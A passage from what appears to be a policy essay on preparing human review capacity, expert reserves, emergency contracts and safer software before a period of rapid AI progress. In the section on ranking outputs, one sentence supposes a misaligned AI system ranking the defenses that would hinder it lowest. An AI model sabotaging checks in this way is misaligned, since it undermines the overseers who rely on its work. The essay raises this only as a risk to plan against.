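Institutions often move faster in an emergency, particularly when the obstacle is a rule. In late March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, Britain's General Medical Council gave temporary registration to more than 11,000 doctors who had given up their registration or license in the previous three years. These doctors could return to work quickly because they were already trained, though not all of them did.

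If six of the eight months in the example were paperwork that officials could waive, late hiring would bring the total to 44,000, close to the 48,000 from having everyone ready. Waiving rules would not help if those six months were training. Skipping a background check would also bring back the risk the check was meant to reduce.

Britain's codebreaking center at Bletchley Park shows how far a government can expand a secret, highly technical organization in wartime. It grew from about 200 staff in 1939 to about 9,000 by January 1945, roughly doubling every year on average. At that pace, a similar organization could double its staff once in a 12-month crunch time. The comparison is loose, since Bletchley's growth also depended on how many machines it had and how many enemy messages Britain intercepted.

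Some of Bletchley's first experts arrived quickly because its head, Alastair Denniston, had begun recruiting before the war. He drew up a list of academics willing to serve and arranged training for some of them. The mathematician Alan Turing took a course in advance and reported for duty on September 4, 1939, the day after Britain declared war. Most people who joined later operated machines, typed messages and kept indexes, which let the expert codebreakers spend more time on problems only they could solve.

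In a much smaller American effort in 2024, the Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 people in a sprint for its AI Corps, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The government's main AI testing center had about half that many staff a year later. But some of the AI Corps hires resigned soon after joining or accepted the next administration's offer to leave.

### Checking the most valuable outputs first

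Defenders can get more from the reviewers they have by choosing what to check. In the 12-month example, suppose 10% of the outputs account for 80% of the value. Each month AI produces 1,000 very valuable outputs and 9,000 much less valuable ones, and the original team can check 2,000 of them.

If the team picks outputs at random, it captures 20% of the value. If it ranks them perfectly, it checks all 1,000 of the best and 1,000 others, and captures 82%. The middle row of the table assumes a ranking that puts 60% of the best outputs among the first 2,000 and leaves the rest in random order.

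| Ranking | 100 reviewers | 100 more from month 9 | 200 from the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| Finds 60% of the best outputs | 51% | 55% | 63% |
| Perfect | 82% | 84% | 87% |

The original team gains more from even the imperfect ranking than it would from doubling in size. Ranking also reduces the share of the value lost by hiring late instead of early, from 13 percentage points without ranking to eight with the imperfect ranking and three with the perfect one.

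AI output can also be more valuable when defenders can rank it. If AI produced twice as many outputs of the same mix, a team with a perfect ranking could spend all its time checking the best 2,000. Doubling AI labor can therefore nearly double the value of the checked outputs without increasing their number.

Ranking works better in some fields than in others. Software flaws are fairly easy to rank, although Claude has often overrated their severity. In alignment research, people may not know which results matter until long after they need them. A misaligned AI system doing the ranking could put the defenses that would most hinder it at the bottom of the list.

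The value of the remaining outputs also depends on the threat. A hospital that fixes the flaws that account for 82% of its risk is much safer against criminals who try a few common attacks, but it may be little safer against a determined attacker who can search until they find an unfixed flaw.

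## Which early investments relieve the bottlenecks

Defenders who cannot count on hiring people during crunch time can prepare before it starts. But preparation costs money every year, and AI will be able to do some of the same work later for much less.

### What to do now and what to leave for AI

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for speeding up the AI applications that would most help people through a period of rapid AI progress, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation and alignment research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the main obstacle for some of these applications to be something other than AI, so they recommend building better interfaces, developing supporting technology such as privacy systems, and preparing important institutions to adopt new tools quickly.

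Such work might bring an application forward by only a few weeks if companies already want to build it, or by years if they don't. When AI improves every month, even a few weeks could put a defense in place before the threat it is meant to stop. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also accept that AI will soon make some current work obsolete. If people can wait for AI to do a task cheaply, they can spend their time on something else.

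Suppose a study of emergency vaccine law costs $200,000 today, and AI could write it for $2,000 in two years. Paying for it now makes sense only if having it two years sooner is worth more than $198,000. But persuading a legislature to change the law may take years, however cheap the study becomes.

In her 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra recommends preparing whatever has a long lead time and whatever future AI systems will be relatively bad at. Her examples include social consensus and stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment, which take time to make even if AI can design them instantly. An idea such as a US-China treaty to slow AI and use computing power for defense may need years of public discussion before officials consider it an option. AI systems could then work out the details, since they will understand the situation better than anyone does now.

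Both positions would give a defender little reason to stockpile analysis and good reason to start early on staff, permissions and agreements. They differ mainly in emphasis. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put more weight on building AI tools, and suggest that around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on this. Cotra gives more attention to what AI cannot speed up.

The table sorts such investments into four kinds, with rough estimates for each.

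| Investment | Example | Lead time | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | A reserve of cleared AI experts | About a year | Millions of dollars a year | About two years without upkeep |
| More output per person | Triage tools and paid help for maintainers | Weeks to months | Low for tools, millions a year for staff | Tools last until better AI arrives |
| Decisions prepared in advance | Emergency contracts and powers | Months to years | Low until someone uses them | Until the law or the threat changes |
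| Less need for review | Safer programming languages | Years | Low for new code, high for old code | As long as the software |

### Reserves and fellowships

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wants the US government to create a reserve corps of AI experts from companies, universities and nonprofits. Members would get security clearances and train together before any crisis. The government could then call them up for short periods, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. This is the only one of the institute's six recommendations that it thinks might be enough by itself.

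President Trump ordered something similar on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until October 3, to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, but set no size or budget for the reserve.

On December 1 the office published a draft recruitment page for an on-call AI reserve and quickly took it down, according to Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026). Members would keep their usual jobs and advise the military during emergencies. A spokesperson said staff had published the page by mistake, but that it reflected the president's order. The office was still working with ethics officials on conflict-of-interest rules.

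The draft page required applicants to be US citizens who already had security clearances. A reserve with those requirements could make cleared experts easier to reach, but it would not increase their number.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* proposes a reserve that would process security clearances in advance. The advocacy group wants Congress to create it through the annual defense bill, because Trump's version has no dedicated funding and a later president could drop it. The right-leaning America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls for a reserve, which would be part-time and attached to the US Tech Force, a federal program that hires technologists for two years.

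The Tech Force is the largest of these schemes so far. It had brought in about 500 engineers by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). The program includes a recruiting drive for the Pentagon, described in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026). Horizon, which places experts in government, started an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in June to get experienced people into federal offices faster.

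| Scheme | Status in early December 2026 | People |
|---|---|---|
| US Tech Force | Operating | About 500 |
| Horizon's rapid-response fellowship | Launched in June | No published figure |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve | Ordered in June, draft page withdrawn | No published figure |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's reserve corps | Proposal | None |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's cleared reserve | Proposal | None |
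| America First Policy Institute's Tech Force Reserve | Proposal | None |

The 500 engineers have full-time jobs across many agencies, so they are not a reserve, and probably only some are AI security specialists. Someone who joined in November 2026 for two years would leave in November 2028, possibly before crunch time begins.

Dagens also reports that more than 1,000 people have left CISA. That is more than twice as many as the Tech Force has hired for the whole government. Keeping a cleared specialist requires no lead time, while a replacement's first Top Secret clearance takes about eight months and costs the agency more than $5,000. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommends an inventory of the AI security experts each agency already has, including their skills and clearances. This would cost little and help in almost any crisis.

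### Tools and paid help for maintainers

Better tools can raise output without adding staff. If five engineers each spend 20 hours a week on bug reports, cutting the time per report from four hours to three lets the team check 33 reports a week instead of 25. Matching that increase by hiring would take between one and two more engineers.

In May 2026 Anthropic released tools that help Claude map a program, scan it, triage the findings and write reports. Another tool identifies the parts of a program attackers are most likely to target. Anthropic offered these tools to qualifying customers' security teams, so they may help companies more than they help volunteers.

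Anthropic partnered with Alpha-Omega to help open-source maintainers process and triage security reports. Alpha-Omega is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that pays for security work on widely used software. There appear to be no published figures for how many hours the partnership has saved maintainers.

The triage workload is small enough for a funder to pay for. Between May and November, Anthropic's reports grew by about 150 a week. If each report took four hours to handle, the work would take 600 hours a week, or 15 full-time engineers. The Institute for Progress estimates that a government specialist costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, the engineers would cost about $5 million a year.

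These engineers could remove duplicates and rank the rest, but they would be strangers to most of the 680 projects and could not publish fixes for them. Paying people who already work on a project avoids this problem. Alpha-Omega began funding a full-time security developer for the Python programming language in 2023. Python is still on Stenberg's list of projects struggling with AI-found vulnerabilities, so one paid specialist was not enough, although the backlog might be worse without one.

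A better AI model could make today's triage tools obsolete within months. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would still build such tools if they help during a critical period or produce something lasting. For example, each report that a maintainer accepts or rejects could help train a better checker.

### Contracts and powers agreed in advance

Institutions can make some decisions before they know exactly what will happen. In the example of the hospital with a flaw in its patient monitors, AI cut the time to install a patch from 60 days to 43. If the hospital had also decided in advance who was responsible for the monitors and authorized urgent patches, it would have saved another 15 days and installed the patch in 28.

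Governments can also arrange contracts before a crisis. Under normal US rules, choosing a vendor can take up to two years, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. An agency can instead choose several vendors in advance, agree on general terms, and order specific work when it needs it. The institute also suggests "zero-hour" arrangements, which pay experts a retainer so that they can start at once. These experts can get their security clearances ahead of time.

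Emergency powers can be useful long after they are created. In 2004 Congress allowed the FDA to authorize unapproved medical products during emergencies. The agency used that power 16 years later for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, so authorization didn't have to wait for a new law.

A prepared decision also needs a trigger, a condition that puts it into effect. Before the 2009 flu pandemic, several European governments had signed vaccine contracts that would take effect once the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. This let manufacturers start on orders without new negotiations. But the declaration depended on how far the virus had spread, regardless of how dangerous it was, and the flu was milder than feared, so governments ended up with large surpluses. Under a better contract, governments might have ordered a small amount at first and more if the death rate passed a set level.

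A foundation could use a similar design for AI labor. Its board might let two directors spend up to $50 million once AI systems pass a chosen test of biodefense research, and require a full vote for anything more. A false alarm would then cost at most $50 million, rather than the billions that the foundation in Wiblin's scenario hesitates to spend.

Cotra's experience suggests that grantmakers can move quickly when each decision is small. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, hundreds of people lost grants its foundation had promised them. Open Philanthropy issued an emergency call for proposals, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She couldn't look into any of them in depth, and that lack of scrutiny would be a much bigger problem with a billion-dollar purchase.

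Money set aside for crunch time may also buy less than planned, because everyone will want computing power at once. Cotra suggests a foundation could own chips, rent them out in normal times and switch them to defensive work when needed. The foundation would still need an AI company's permission to run the latest models on them. Shares in chipmakers are a simpler hedge, since they would probably rise with the price of computing power.

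### Software that needs less checking

Defenders can also reduce the number of flaws that need review. In older programming languages such as C, a small mistake can let a program read or change memory it should not touch, and attackers often exploit such mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes.

Google reported in 2024 that memory mistakes had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Its engineers achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and left most of the old code alone. This is good evidence for the investment, but the benefits took five years to build up. Safer languages also don't prevent many other flaws, such as the missing check that allowed the certificate forgery in wolfSSL.

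Formal verification can rule out more kinds of error, but it used to take a huge amount of labor. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years for roughly 9,000 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years.

AI agents now write long formal proofs in weeks, so paying people to write them by hand is a poor use of money. Specifications are a better early investment. For example, engineers who run a power grid could start agreeing now on what its software must never do, and leave AI to prove that the software meets those requirements.

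Some protections work even when a flaw goes unpatched. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, detailed activity logs and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many organizations could add these within months, and they already help against ordinary attackers.

### What happened when clearance investigations sped up

US security clearance reform is a useful test of investing in one stage of a process. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the backlog of background investigations fell by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000 cases, and investigations became faster.

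The longest delay then moved from investigation to adjudication. In the summer of 2025, investigation was by far the slowest stage for high-risk positions across the government. By mid-2026, adjudication took longer than investigation for defense contractors' staff, according to ClearanceJobs.

| Average days | High-risk positions, summer 2025 | Contractors' Top Secret clearances, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
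| Initiation | 12 | 20 |
| Investigation | 168 | 97 |
| Adjudication | 40 | 126 |
| Total | 220 | 243 |

The two columns cover different groups of people, so they do not prove that adjudication slowed down. Adjudicators may already have been slow with contractors in 2025. But clearing a backlog sends extra work to the next stage. A 56% fall to 117,000 means the backlog started at about 266,000, so investigators closed about 149,000 more cases than they opened. If the government did not expand adjudication at the same time, many applicants would have moved from one queue to another.

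The gain in investigations did not last either. Applications began rising in February 2026, and the backlog has since grown to more than 152,000. A temporary push can clear a backlog, but keeping it small requires enough permanent staff to handle the usual number of new cases and some spare capacity for surges.

Other parts of the reform sped up adjudication or let people start work before it finished. In 2025, 34 agencies used automated checks to approve more than 102,000 simple cases, saving an estimated 41 days each. Thirteen agencies let more than 144,000 people begin work after a preliminary decision, an average of 132 days early. Many of those jobs involve no classified information, so the gain could be much smaller for an AI expert whose job does.

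A funder of software security could face the same problem. In the pipeline example, maintainers could check fixes for 40 flaws a week and release managers could ship 60. If the funder can afford to add capacity for 30 more flaws a week and adds it all to the maintainers, output rises only to 60. Adding 25 to the maintainers' capacity and five to the release managers' would raise output to 65.

For the AI reserve, the government would have to fund recruitment, clearances, ethics reviews and training together, and decide who can call members up. Even an expert who already has a clearance can't help in a crisis if an ethics ruling takes three months.

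### When a reserve pays for itself

There are good reasons not to build capacity too early. An expert's knowledge of AI systems can go out of date within a year or two. The rules for contractors require a new clearance for anyone who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information. AI may also take over the job before anyone calls up the reserve. Cotra has already found her own forecasts of AI progress too conservative.

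Governments also tend to neglect things they rarely use. The United States gave out about 85 million N95 masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic and mostly did not replace them. When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 12 million.

A simple calculation can help a government decide whether a reserve is worth the money. If it costs C a year and the government keeps it for n years, it pays for itself when

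Chance of need × value of the time saved > n × C

Suppose the reserve has 200 members who train for 20 days a year. A specialist who costs $350,000 a year costs about $1,500 per working day, so training would cost $6 million. With another $2 million for clearances and administration, C is $8 million. The table shows how much the time saved would have to be worth for the reserve to break even.

| Years kept | 5% chance of need | 20% chance | 50% chance |
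|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $320 million | $80 million | $32 million |
| 5 | $800 million | $200 million | $80 million |
| 10 | $1.6 billion | $400 million | $160 million |

Hiring and clearing an expert from scratch takes 11 to 14 months, so a reserve that is ready in two weeks saves about a year. If a reserve kept for five years has a 20% chance of being needed, that year must be worth $200 million for the reserve to break even. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. In a crisis of that size, the reserve would break even if starting sooner prevented about 4% of the damage.

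Less favorable assumptions change the answer. If half the members cannot come because their employers need them, the value of the reserve might fall by half. A 50% chance that AI has already taken over their work would halve it again. The reserve would then have to prevent about 15% of the damage, and it is much less certain that it could.

For $8 million a year, the government could instead employ about 23 permanent specialists, who would be useful every day and could find and supervise outside experts in a crisis. A reserve of 200 with nobody inside the government to direct it would probably achieve less than a smaller reserve with a few permanent staff.

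The government can renew the reserve one year at a time instead of committing for ten years. The reserve is worth renewing as long as the chance of needing it that year, multiplied by the value of the time saved, is more than C. If the time saved is worth $200 million, the chance has to be above 4%. If AI becomes good enough to do the members' work safely, the value falls and the government can close the reserve.

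### Preparing without a known date

Nobody knows when crunch time will begin, or whether it will. The value of some investments depends heavily on the start date, while others are useful almost regardless of it.

| Investment | Crunch time in six months | Crunch time in five years | No crunch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping cleared specialists | Helps at once | Helps if they stay and keep learning | Useful for ordinary threats |
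| Paid help for maintainers | Helps within months | Helps throughout | Fixes more flaws |
| Emergency contracts and spending rules | Simple ones could be ready | Ready if someone updates them | Useful in other emergencies |
| Reserve that clears new members | Too late for most | Ready if members keep training | Mostly unused |
| Safer languages for new code | Little effect | Far fewer memory mistakes | Far fewer memory mistakes |
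| Training new domain experts | Too late | First graduates ready | Useful in their fields |

Keeping specialists and paying maintainers both do well in every column because the shortages they address already exist. Simple emergency rules also do well because they cost little. The case for a large reserve depends more on a crisis arriving within a few years but not within a few months.

Long training programs need a larger payoff because they may finish too late. Suppose there is a 60% chance that crunch time begins within five years. A program that takes five years to produce its first experts would then have only a 40% chance of being ready in time. Counting only its value during crunch time, each dollar would have to do 2.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on something available immediately. Training virologists might still meet that standard, since no amount of money could produce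 them at the last minute and they would also help with ordinary outbreaks.
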